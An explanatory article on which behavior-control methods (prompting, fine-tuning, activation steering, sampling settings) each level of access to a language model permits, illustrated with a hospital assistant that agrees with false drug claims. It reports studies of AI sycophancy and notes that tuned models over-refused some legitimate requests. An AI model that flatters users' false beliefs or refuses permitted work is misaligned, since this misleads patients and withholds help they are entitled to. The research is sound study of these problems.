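# Which behavior-control methods each level of access to a language model permits

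## Three ways to change a model's behavior and three levels of access

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes its output using a large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets in training and which stay fixed while the model runs. People who build on a model often want it to behave differently. They can change the input text (prompting), the weights (fine-tuning), or the numbers the model computes between input and output (activation steering).

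A person's access to a model determines which of these methods they can use. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through servers run by the developer or a cloud partner. Most customers of a closed model use it through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma 3 or Meta's Llama 3, publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them.

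### From text to next-token scores

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The length of that list is the model's hidden width, which is 4,096 in Llama 2 7B, a seven-billion-weight model used in much of the early steering research.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), which presented an early steering method, describes the route. Each layer performs two computations, attention (which brings in information from earlier tokens) and a feedforward network (which transforms each token's vector separately), and adds the results to the vector it received. This running vector, which every layer reads and adds to, is the residual stream. If h is the residual stream at the entrance to a layer and f stands for the layer's computations,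 then slightly simplified:

h at the next layer = h + f(h)

The weights are the matrices in f that multiply the vectors. Activations are the numbers that these multiplications and additions produce, including the residual stream. When two users ask different questions, the model uses the same weights but computes different activations.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. Some APIs return the logarithms of a subset of these probabilities, called log-probabilities. The program then uses a sampling rule to pick one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next token.

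Each of the three methods acts at a different point in this loop, and there is a fourth point at the exit. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a software library from IBM Research, sorts all control methods by these four points. In its notation, p_θ(x) is a model with weights θ that receives a prompt x.

- Input control rewrites the prompt before the model receives it: p_θ(σ(x)).
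- Structural control replaces the weights θ with new weights θ′, by fine-tuning or by merging with another model: p_θ′(x).
- State control leaves the weights alone and alters activations or attention through hooks, small pieces of code that run in the middle of the computation: p_θ^h(x), where h stands for the hooks.
- Output control changes how the program picks tokens from the scores: d(p_θ)(x). It can raise or lower particular scores, restrict the permitted output, or search among several continuations.

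Miehling and colleagues call all four of these "steering". In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) use the word only for additions to the activations. The narrower sense is the useful one for questions of access, because changing activations requires a permission that changing prompts does not.

### The three methods on one example

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant for patients, and the assistant keeps agreeing with false medical claims. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested for it by asking five models to write text that treats two names for one drug as two drugs. For example, a request might ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. Earlier work by the same group had shown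 that the models could match such names almost perfectly, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied in all 50 cases.

The hospital prompts the assistant by adding written instructions to its input. Chen and colleagues first added a line that allowed the model to reject the request, and GPT-4o then refused 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 refused 32. When they also told the models to recall the relevant facts about the drugs first, both refused 47 of 50 and gave the right reason. With the same two hints, Llama 3 8B, the smallest open-weight model in the test, went from 1 to 33 refusals out of 50, but without a correct explanation. Chen and colleagues also point out that whoever writes the factual hint has to know in advance which fact the next user will get wrong.

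To fine-tune the assistant, the hospital supplies examples of the behavior it wants. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 illogical drug requests, each paired with a clear refusal, and then tested them on cancer drugs that were not in the training set. Out of 100 illogical requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 12 before training and all 100 after, giving the correct reason for 79. Llama 3 8B went from 30 refusals to 99, with 70 correct reasons. The tuned models also refused some legitimate requests. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 of 20 and Llama 3 8B with 12. Chen and colleagues consider the trade-off acceptable because the models explained each refusal. A hospital might disagree, though 20 requests are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

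Training can adjust every weight in the model, but for large models this is expensive, and many practitioners train an adapter instead. The usual kind comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA* (short for low-rank adaptation). Take one weight matrix W with d rows and d columns. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and d columns, where the rank r is a small number such as 4 or 8. The product BA has the same shape as W, and so

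W becomes W + BA

B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. After training, the operator can add BA to W, which lets the tuned model run as fast as the original. The operator can later subtract BA to restore the original model.

To steer the assistant, the hospital supplies pairs of contrasting answers and a number for the strength. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) uses a typical recipe. It starts from 100 questions in which a user states a false belief, each with one answer that endorses the belief and one that corrects it. The model processes both answers, and the software records the average residual stream at layer 20 over the words of each answer. The steering vector v is the mean difference between the two:

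v = (1/N) Σ (activation for the sycophantic answer − activation for the truthful answer)

While the model generates text, the software adds a multiple of v to the residual stream:

h becomes h + αv

*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) explains that, in the same basic method, a positive strength α makes the model more sycophantic and a negative α makes it less so. The operator also chooses where to add the vector. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* adds it at three neighboring layers and only at the latest token, while the implementation of the basic method in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling* adds it at one layer and at every token.

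*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), which introduced this averaging method, gives an example in which Llama 2 7B responds to a user who is enthusiastic about eating only dessert. With the sycophancy vector added at layer 13 with a multiplier of 2, the model called the plan a great idea. With a multiplier of −2, it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar, calories and fat. However, subtracting the vector does not always make the model correct the user. When Miehling and colleagues applied the method to the chat version of the same model, the unsteered model sided with a user who had introduced herself as a renowned researcher. The steered model replied that it had no personal opinions, which would not be firm enough for a patient with a false belief about a drug.

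Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, come closest to the hospital's case. They worked with two open-weight models from Google, the medical model MedGemma 1.5 4B and the general model Gemma 3 12B, and left all weights unchanged. For each behavior they used 140 training pairs, in which one ending holds to the patient's record and the other gives in to the user. They recorded the output of every attention head (one of the parallel units that make up the attention step) and trained a probe on each. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations, and here it had to tell the two endings apart. The team took the heads with the most accurate probes, kept those that made a causal difference to the behavior, and computed a direction for each. They also trained detectors that read the user's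 latest message and return a number between 0 and 1, one for false claims and one for pressure. With g for the detector's output, the change is

h becomes h + α·g·v

for each behavior, and on a calm question, where g is near zero, almost nothing happens. On ordinary questions the detectors opened only about 4% of the time for false claims and 2% for pressure.

The test consisted of 600 sequences per model, each with four increasingly insistent messages that contradicted the patient's record. Unsteered MedGemma gave way in 570. Steering made it resist for longer in 551 sequences and give way sooner in 12. For Gemma, the corresponding counts were 487 and 48. An automated judge scored the answers, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Tripathi and colleagues report that steering had a computing overhead of 1.85× for MedGemma and 1.03× for Gemma. They also checked whether steering made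 the models too resistant to correction, by planting a wrong earlier answer and asking for a recheck. In 2 of 100 cases, steered MedGemma rejected information that the record supported.

Chen and Tripathi used different models and tests, so these results can't be used to rank the three methods. A steering vector also does not exist for every behavior in every model. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a failure to find one for giving in under pushback.

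The problem has also changed since the GPT-4 era. Tripathi and colleagues tested 18 unsteered models on ten patient records at five levels of pressure, with scores from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 5 never fell below 0.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol never below 0.8, while most of the small open-weight models dropped to zero at the highest level. On this test, the hospital would get most of the benefit of steering by switching to a stronger model. Ten records is a small sample, though. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) measured how often models change a diagnosis to suit a patient's belief, and found that larger scale and medical fine-tuning reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

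### How large each change is, and how long it lasts

A steering vector has as many entries as the residual stream is wide, so at a width of 4,096 it consists of 4,096 numbers. An adapter is larger. *BaRA* (2026), a paper on a variant of LoRA, gives the general count: for a square matrix of width d, LoRA cuts the numbers to train from d² to 2rd. *BLoB* (2024), on another variant, offers rank 8 on a 4,096-by-4,096 attention matrix as an example. The arithmetic is then:

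| Change | Count | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One steering vector | d | 4,096 |
| A rank-8 adapter on one square matrix | 2 × 8 × 4,096 | 65,536 |
| The full matrix | 4,096² | 16,777,216 |

An adapter usually covers many matrices. In a model with 32 layers and two adapted matrices in each, it contains about 4.2 million numbers, which is still small compared with the model. When Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Some steering packages are smaller than one full vector. In a worked example from Tripathi and colleagues, the anti-hallucination part for MedGemma has 256 numbers and one scale factor for each of four heads, or 1,028 numbers in all, plus the detector.

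At two bytes per number, a steering vector takes up about 8 kilobytes, less than many system prompts (the standing instructions an operator places before every conversation), so a customer could easily attach one to an API request. The vector's size therefore doesn't explain why an API might not offer steering.

The changes also differ in how long they last. A prompt affects the conversation that contains it. An adapter affects every request the tuned model handles until the operator removes it. A steering vector acts only while the software adds it, and the operator can raise, lower or drop it from one token to the next. Ostermann and colleagues therefore recommend weight changes for behavior that should be global and persistent, prompting for quick and exploratory changes, and steering for conditional or temporary changes. They base these recommendations on their reading of published results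 and call their ratings indicative. They also warn that models store many concepts in overlapping form, so a vector aimed at one behavior may disturb another.

### Access as permission to read and write

An outsider might want to read or write a model's inputs, outputs, weights and activations. Each level of access determines which of these they can read and which they can write.

With API-only access, a customer can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. The customer can usually also adjust a few settings that affect how the server picks tokens, and some providers return log-probabilities for the most likely tokens. The customer cannot see or change how the model computes token scores from the input.

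A fine-tuning service also lets customers change a model's weights indirectly. The customer uploads examples or a reward function (a program that scores the model's answers), and the provider runs the training on its own machines. The customer gets a private variant of the model that they can query but not inspect. Several companies sell or have sold this service for some of their closed models. The two models in the experiment by Chen and colleagues needed different access. OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-4o-mini private, so the training had to run on OpenAI's servers, whereas anyone with the hardware can train Llama 3 8B.

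Open weights give full access. Someone who runs the model on a machine they control can read and change every weight and activation, train the model with any method, and keep the modified model.

Researchers who study AI audits use a related scale borrowed from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them and analyze the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as sampling probabilities or some activations. White-box access is full access to weights, activations and gradients (which training uses to calculate how to adjust each weight), plus the ability to fine-tune. "De facto white-box" access, which falls just short of white-box, lets a user run any process on the model indirectly but not copy its weights.

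Casper also co-wrote a later version, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). It keeps the three colors and combines them with the information a company discloses to define Access Levels 1 to 3. Its purpose is to settle what outside evaluators should receive before a model's release.

The two papers disagree about fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues allow it only with de facto white-box access or higher. Charnock and colleagues place training on one's own data at grey-box and training with one's own loss function (the formula that defines what counts as an error) at white-box. This later classification describes commercial services better, because the customer supplies the data while the provider controls the procedure. The papers nearly agree on steering. Casper and colleagues place attacks on a model's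 internal representations, which require the same access as steering, at de facto white-box and above. Charnock and colleagues list observing activations as grey-box and changing them as white-box, although their discussion mentions attacks on internal representations under both headings.

The table shows which methods each level of access permits. De facto white-box access has its own column because it lets someone use a model freely without being able to take a copy of it.

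| Method | Permission it needs | API-only | Fine-tuning service | De facto white-box | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Write inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changing how the program picks tokens | Write outputs | Only the settings on offer | Only the settings on offer | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on one's own examples | Write weights through the provider | No | Yes, within the provider's rules | Yes | Yes |
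| Fine-tuning with any loss function | Write weights freely | No | No, though some services accept a reward function | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting a behavior with a probe | Read activations | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Steering with one's own vector | Read and write activations | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping a copy of the model | Read weights | No | No | No | Yes |

Steering needs both read and write access to activations because the operator reads them to build the vector and writes to them to apply it. Reading another model's activations is a poor substitute. Tripathi and colleagues selected new heads, directions and strengths for each of their two models.

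### Where the levels do not form a ladder

Real access arrangements do not always follow the scale that the table's columns suggest, in which each level includes the one before. A customer of a fine-tuning service can change a model's weights but cannot read its activations. A researcher might be able to read the activations of a model that the provider lets no one change. Charnock and colleagues put both permissions in the grey-box category, but the two permissions have different uses. The fine-tuning customer could fix the hospital's assistant with 300 examples but could judge the fix only by the assistant's answers. The researcher could train a probe to warn when the assistant is about to give in, and could compute the steering vector but not apply it.

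Reading activations can itself help an auditor check a model's behavior. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' politics. Sample conversations can reveal pandering but cannot rule it out. If no classifier could predict from the model's internal representations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats both groups the same.

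The color scale measures how much of a model an auditor can see, and it can mislead about how much someone can control the model's behavior. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, and they count log-probabilities as grey-box access, as do the two other papers. An ordinary API that returns log-probabilities is therefore grey-box, though its customers can still change the model's behavior only through the prompt and the settings. Conversely, Charnock and colleagues list under black-box access a version of the model without its training to refuse harmful requests, and the option to switch off the input and output filters. Those change what a user can get from the model far more than log-probabilities do, and ordinary API customers do not receive them.

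A user's level of access depends on how they run the model as well as on whether its weights are open. If the hospital pays a hosting company to use Llama 3 through the company's API, it can only send and receive text, as with a closed model, even though Llama 3 has open weights. If it instead rents a server and loads the weights itself, it can do everything in the last column. Many users choose the API because of cost, at least for large models. Tripathi and colleagues ran their 4- and 12-billion-weight models on a machine with one consumer graphics card, whereas a model the size of GPT-3 needs 350 gigabytes for its weights alone.

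A company that downloads a model and serves it with fast software may have every permission in the table and still need to do engineering work before it can add a steering vector. State control needs hooks, and Miehling and colleagues built their library on Hugging Face's transformers software because it gives access to a model's internals. They acknowledge that transformers runs much more slowly than programs optimized for serving many requests, such as vLLM, which did not readily support the hooks they needed. An add-on that brings hooks to vLLM appeared in 2026, and they were working to support it.

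A user with de facto white-box access can prompt, train, probe and steer a model without having a copy of its weights. While the arrangement lasts, the hospital's assistant would behave just as it would on the hospital's own machines. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's fine-tuning API for GPT-3.5 as an existing case of an outsider running an algorithm on hidden weights, but say that auditors would need far more flexible interfaces. The provider can still monitor what the user does, refuse a particular operation, or end the arrangement, whereas a developer has no such power over copies of the weights that people have downloaded.

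## What an API-only user can control

An API-only customer's request contains text for the model to read and settings for the server. The customer can write almost anything in the text. The settings have never given customers access to the model's weights or activations, and providers have withdrawn several of them from their newest models.

### Messages and their order of authority

A request to a chat model is a list of messages, each with a role. The system message, which OpenAI also calls the developer message, contains standing instructions from the business that built the application. User messages contain what the end user types. The list also includes the model's earlier replies and the results of any tools it has used, such as a web search. The model receives the list as one sequence of tokens, with markers between the messages.

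Providers train their models to give some messages priority over others. OpenAI's intended order, published in its Model Spec, puts OpenAI's own rules first, the developer's instructions second and the user's third. Text in a web page or a file has no authority by default. If the hospital uses the system message to tell the assistant never to confirm a false claim about a drug, and a patient tells it to agree with everything, a model that follows this order will obey the hospital.

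The model learns this ranking in training and may not always follow it. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, warns that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, can be more sensitive to instructions in the files it reads. Conflicting guidance in such a file may make the model stop work early. OpenAI suggests adding a line to the prompt saying that the user's instructions take priority over those in the file, but the model may not follow that line either.

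Developers can add instructions during a conversation as well as at the start. Claude Opus 4.8 began to accept system messages after a user's turn in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. The hospital could use this feature to restate the patient's record to the assistant after the third insistent message. OpenAI's "mid-turn steering" lets a user send further instructions while GPT-6 is still working. Despite its name, it is a form of prompting and does not give the user access to activations.

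The customer can also put worked examples in the prompt. The hospital could copy all 300 refusals that Chen and colleagues used for training into its system message. If they came to 60,000 tokens, they would fit within the million tokens that Claude Fable 5.1 can read at once. The hospital would have to include them in every request, which at Anthropic's list prices would add 60 cents each time, or 1.5 cents when the server reuses a stored copy.

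Anthropic has recently restricted one kind of input control, the rewriting of earlier messages. Its newest models reason before they answer, and the API returns that reasoning in sealed "thinking blocks", which the developer sends back with the next request. If a developer changes the system prompt or an earlier message and then sends back a block from a later turn, Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, rejects the request from any account. Fable 5.1 does so by default for accounts opened since August 31. Anthropic says it started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there related to distillation, the training of another model on a model's outputs.

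### Output schemas and reasoning effort

An output schema describes the form an answer must take, such as a field that contains only "true" or "false". The server can enforce the schema by blocking, at each step, every token that would break that form. The hospital could require a field that records whether two names refer to the same drug. The schema would guarantee that a completed answer contains "true" or "false" in that field, but the value could be wrong. An answer that the server cuts off early may break the form.

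Developers often use schemas for tool calls, in which the model fills in a form that other software then processes. Developers could force Claude Fable 5 to call a particular tool, but Fable 5.1 rejects such requests. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* tells developers to ask for the call in the prompt and to set a strict schema. The schema guarantees the format of any call the model makes, but developers can no longer guarantee that the model will make one.

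Reasoning effort controls how much the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels, from low to max. Anthropic calls effort the primary control for "steering" Claude Opus 5, again in a looser sense than activation steering. The customer cannot use effort to choose the model's conclusion. Anthropic also warns that the highest setting can lead to overthinking on simple tasks, and that lower effort does not reliably shorten the visible answer.

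### Control through next-token scores

Some settings act on the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature T of 1 leaves the scores unchanged, and a lower temperature favors the highest-scoring token more strongly. A token bias b changes one token's score from z_i to z_i + b, which multiplies that token's odds against every other token by exp(b / T).

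Suppose the hospital's assistant has written "Acetaminophen and Tylenol are", and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The model gives "different" a score of 2, "identical" a score of 1 and "similar" a score of 0. The correct word is "identical".

| Change | "different" | "identical" | "similar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
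| Bias of +2 on "identical" | 25.9% | 70.5% | 3.5% |
| Scores from two small models added | 11.1% | 82.1% | 6.7% |

Temperature can't correct the model's wrong preference for "different" over "identical", because it never changes which tokens are more likely than others. At a temperature near zero, the model would choose "different" almost every time. A logit bias toward "identical" corrects the error, but an API applies the same bias throughout the answer, so "identical" would also become more likely in a sentence about two drugs that really do differ.

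The last row shows a method that adapts to the context. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, describe an earlier version called DExperts. It uses two small models, one trained on text with the desired property and one on text with the opposite property, and adds the difference between their scores to the scores of the main model. The hospital could do something similar with a small open-weight model before and after fine-tuning:

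z = z_large + (z_small, tuned − z_small, untuned)

If tuning lowers the small model's score for "different" by 1.5 and raises its score for "identical" by 1.5, the combined scores are 0.5, 2.5 and 0, which give the probabilities in the table. The small models compute new scores at every step, so the adjustment can raise the score for "identical" here and for "different" elsewhere. All the models must use the same vocabulary so that their scores can be combined token by token.

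To combine scores in this way, the hospital needs the large model's score for every token that the small models might promote. Log-probabilities would do if the list were complete. At temperature 1,

log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

so each log-probability differs from the score by the same constant, which cancels out when the software converts the results back into probabilities.

A short list of top tokens does not contain enough information to predict the effect of a bias. Suppose the API returns only the top token, "different", at 66.5%. The customer knows that the other two tokens share 33.5% but not how they divide it. If "identical" has 24.5%, a bias of 2 raises it to 70.5%. If "identical" has 9.0% and "similar" has 24.5%, the same bias raises "identical" only to 42.2%. Real vocabularies often have more than 100,000 tokens, so a short list leaves nearly all the scores unknown.

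The customer also needs a way to put the chosen token into the answer. Prefill allows this by letting the customer write the first words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. For each token, the customer could request one token with its log-probabilities, adjust them on their own machine, choose a token, and add it to the prefilled text. This procedure is slow, but it could approximate score control through an API that offers both log-probabilities and prefill.

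### A 2026 test of score control

An and colleagues tested whether simple word statistics could replace the small models. Their method, SWAI, starts from texts that people have already labeled, such as news articles rewritten for three reading levels. For each token it calculates

s(v) = log odds of v in the target texts − log odds of v in the other texts

and divides the result by its estimated standard error, so that a rare word does not get a high value from a few chance occurrences. The words with the highest values are easy to recognize: "people" and "very" for elementary English, "Thanks" and "help" for polite requests.

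At each generation step, SWAI takes the 100 tokens with the highest model scores. It picks the 50 of these that are most typical of the target texts and adds 1.5 to the score of each. The program then samples the next token as usual. Tokens outside the top 100 never receive the bias, which helps keep the text coherent.

The experiments used two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, and GPT-4o classified the results. The table shows how often GPT-4o's label matched the target. GeDi, one of the methods compared, adjusts the probabilities with a separately trained language model.

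| Task | Prompting | GeDi | DExperts | SWAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level, 8B | 37.1% | 39.0% | 35.1% | 84.5% |
| Reading level, 1B | 28.9% | 37.7% | 15.6% | 71.1% |
| Politeness, 8B | 56.7% | 22.1% | 68.8% | 77.2% |
| Politeness, 1B | 49.5% | 15.6% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| Toxicity | 50.3% | 52.6% | 76.9% | 78.3% |

Much of the effect comes from the word statistics. When An and colleagues shuffled the values among the tokens, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 points. When they asked for elementary text but used the statistics for a different level, accuracy on elementary text fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. The size of the bias also matters. With the larger model, a bias of 1.0 gave 64.7% accuracy on reading level, and biases of 2.0 and 2.5 did worse than 1.5.

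Three human readers identified the intended level in 78% of elementary texts, 63% of intermediate texts and 73% of advanced texts, although the percentages imply only 17 texts per level. SWAI's polite and impolite text was less fluent. With the larger model, its output had a perplexity of 25.9, compared with 18.6 for prompting and 15.6 for DExperts. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and lower values usually mean more natural text.

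The comparison with prompting is weak evidence for users of commercial APIs because both Llama models were base versions without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. On reading level, prompting scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. A modern chat model would probably do much better when asked for simple English. SWAI also controls style through vocabulary, whereas the hospital's problem concerns facts. A fixed table of words cannot account for the fact that "identical" correctly describes acetaminophen and Tylenol but not many other pairs of drugs.

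### Which settings the newest models accept

SWAI doesn't need access to activations, but at every step it has to read the 100 highest token scores and raise 50 of them. The newest closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic allow less than that. The table shows the access available between September and November 2026.

| Control | OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.1 | Google Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
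|---|---|---|---|
| System or developer messages | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Output schema | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Reasoning effort | Low to max | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Temperature | No | Default only | Yes, in a third-party example |
| Log-probabilities | No | Not offered | Unconfirmed |
| Token bias | Not mentioned in the GPT-6 guide | Not offered | Unconfirmed |
| Prefill | Not mentioned in the GPT-6 guide | No | Unconfirmed |

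OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and log-probabilities from any request that uses reasoning. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always use reasoning, but developers can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A customer who wants log-probabilities from the GPT-6 family therefore has to use one of those three models with reasoning turned off. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models also rejected token bias.

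Anthropic has restricted its API settings in steps. Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, stopped accepting temperature together with top-p (a setting that limits the choice to the likeliest tokens), according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*. *Model Migration Guide*, apparently a copy of Anthropic's own notes, lists prefill, once a documented API feature, as an error on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In April 2026, Opus 4.7 began to reject any non-default temperature. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October for high-volume work, has similar restrictions, so they now extend beyond the largest models. The page *Claude Fable 5.1* from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, lists that model's permitted temperature as 1.0 or unset.

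The evidence on Google is weaker. An example in TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, a guide to a third-party software library, sets the temperature of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.3 and top-p to 0.9. Google did not write the example, so it is not proof of which settings Google's current models accept.

Neither OpenAI's guide nor Anthropic's release notes explain the withdrawals. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), a third-party summary, reports Anthropic's comment that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. Developers who wanted repeatable answers therefore lose less, but the comment doesn't explain why Anthropic removed the setting.

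Providers may restrict sampling settings and detailed scores for several reasons. Changing the temperature could damage the hidden reasoning before the answer, where the developer would not see the problem. Detailed scores would help someone copy a model, a concern related to the commercial reasons for withholding steering. Sampling settings can also interfere with watermarks, which are hidden patterns that mark text as AI-generated. Anthropic says that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might lack its watermark if the request changes the temperature. However, Anthropic removed the temperature setting from Opus 4.7 months before announcing that the model's text would carry a watermark, so watermarking may not have influenced the decision.

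### What no request can change

The provider decides how to train the model, and every prompt acts on the trained model. The provider can also add its own text to the model's input. For example, Anthropic added a mention of the 90-second time limit to its code tool's description so that Claude could plan around it. Customers who use the tool also get that text.

Separate programs called classifiers also check text for dangerous content. On Claude Fable 5, they check both the request and the answer as the model writes it. If a classifier flags either one, the API returns a refusal, which may name a category such as biology or cybersecurity. The developer can have another model answer instead, and Anthropic lets cybersecurity refusals from Opus 5 fall back to the older Opus 4.8. These options apply only after the classifier has made its decision. Since September, Anthropic has charged for biology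 refusals even when the model has written nothing because, it says, false alarms in that category are rare.

The provider can change how strict this layer is without the customer doing anything. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions after an update in September. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. A hospital could have gained more from this update than from any rewording of its prompt.

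The provider also decides when to retire a model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two of the models in the drug experiment by Chen and colleagues, on January 14, 2027, and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but lists October 14, 2026 as the notice date for these two, three months before the shutdown. Anthropic gave two months' notice before retiring Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026.

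A prompt that worked on the old model may not work on its replacement. Anthropic advises developers who move to Opus 5 to delete instructions that tell the model to check its work, because Opus 5 already does so and the instruction makes it check too much. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra responds with clarifying questions more often than earlier models and provides sample prompts to reduce this. The hospital would have to repeat its tests each time it was forced to change models. In some cases OpenAI offers dedicated capacity that keeps a retired model available to one customer, and Anthropic lets researchers apply for continued access to some of its retired models.

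## What a fine-tuning service adds, and which closed models still have one

At the start of 2026, customers could fine-tune closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon through hosted services. By November, the only Claude model that customers could fine-tune was no longer available, and OpenAI was weeks away from accepting its last fine-tuning job.

### A hosted job from upload to endpoint

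Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* explains how to fine-tune OpenAI models on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. The hospital would first write a file with one conversation per line, each containing the system message, the patient's question and the answer the hospital wants. The service needs at least 10 examples, but Microsoft warns that 10 won't noticeably change the model and recommends starting with 50 good ones. In a longer conversation, the hospital can mark a reply so that training ignores it. For example, it could keep a bad answer as context and train only on the correction that follows.

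After the upload, the service checks the file's format and size. Providers also screen its content. OpenAI has rejected files that its filters flagged as unsafe, and some customers have complained that their rejected files had passed the company's public moderation tool.

The hospital then chooses a base model and a few settings, such as the number of passes through the data and the size of each training step. Microsoft trains a LoRA adapter. If x is the conversation so far and y_t is the t-th token of the desired answer, standard training on examples adjusts the adapter to reduce the loss

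L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

In the earlier example with three tokens, the model gave the correct word "identical" a probability of 24.5%, which would add 1.41 to the loss. If training raised that probability to 82.1%, the word would add only 0.20.

Training on a small file is cheap. OpenAI charged $25 per million training tokens when it opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning, according to its *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). If the hospital's 300 refusals came to 60,000 tokens, three passes over them would have cost $4.50.

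While the job runs, the hospital can watch the loss and the percentage of tokens that the model predicts correctly. It can also supply a second file, which the service uses only for testing. If the loss keeps falling on the training file but not on the test file, the model is probably memorizing the examples. The service saves a version of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the training file and keeps the latest three, so the hospital can go back to one saved before the memorizing began.

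The provider runs some checks on the tuned model. If a customer pauses a job, Microsoft runs safety evaluations before it releases the checkpoint. OpenAI said in 2024 that it continuously ran automated safety evaluations on tuned models and monitored how customers used them.

Finally, the hospital deploys the model to a private endpoint, an address on the provider's servers that only its own software can use. Microsoft charges an hourly hosting fee even if no requests arrive. It deletes a deployment after 15 days without use, but the customer can deploy the model again. For Gemini 3 and later models, Google charges one and a half times the base model's price for answers from a tuned model. The hospital would still need a prompt. Microsoft advises customers to keep the system message they used in training, as the model may perform worse with a different one.

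### Examples, preferences and rewards

Hosted services offer up to three kinds of training, and the customer supplies something different for each. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer writes the answers the model should imitate. Chen and colleagues did this with their 300 drug requests and refusals. Google Cloud recommends the method for tasks with a well-defined output, such as classification or text in a strict format, and suggests hundreds to thousands of examples.

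For preference tuning, the customer supplies a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. The hospital might pair an answer that corrects the patient politely with one that corrects the patient rudely. The usual algorithm is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Microsoft added for the GPT-4.1 models in 2025. Let r be the tuned model's probability of an answer divided by the original model's probability of the same answer. For each pair, DPO reduces

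L = −log σ(β · [log r(better) − log r(worse)])

where σ is the function 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the better answer twice as likely and the worse answer half as likely, then with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22. The comparison with the original model discourages the tuned one from drifting further than the preferences require.

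In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts (a few dozen can be enough) and a way of scoring answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the service scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The customer must know how to recognize a good answer but does not need to know the ideal one. OpenAI offered this method for its reasoning model o4-mini, with what The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* describes as a programmable grader. Google Cloud lets customers combine up to 16 reward functions with different weights, each returning a score between −1 and 1. A reward function can compare the answer with a reference text, get a grade from a Gemini model, run the customer's Python code, or send the answer to a scoring program that the customer runs on Google's cloud.

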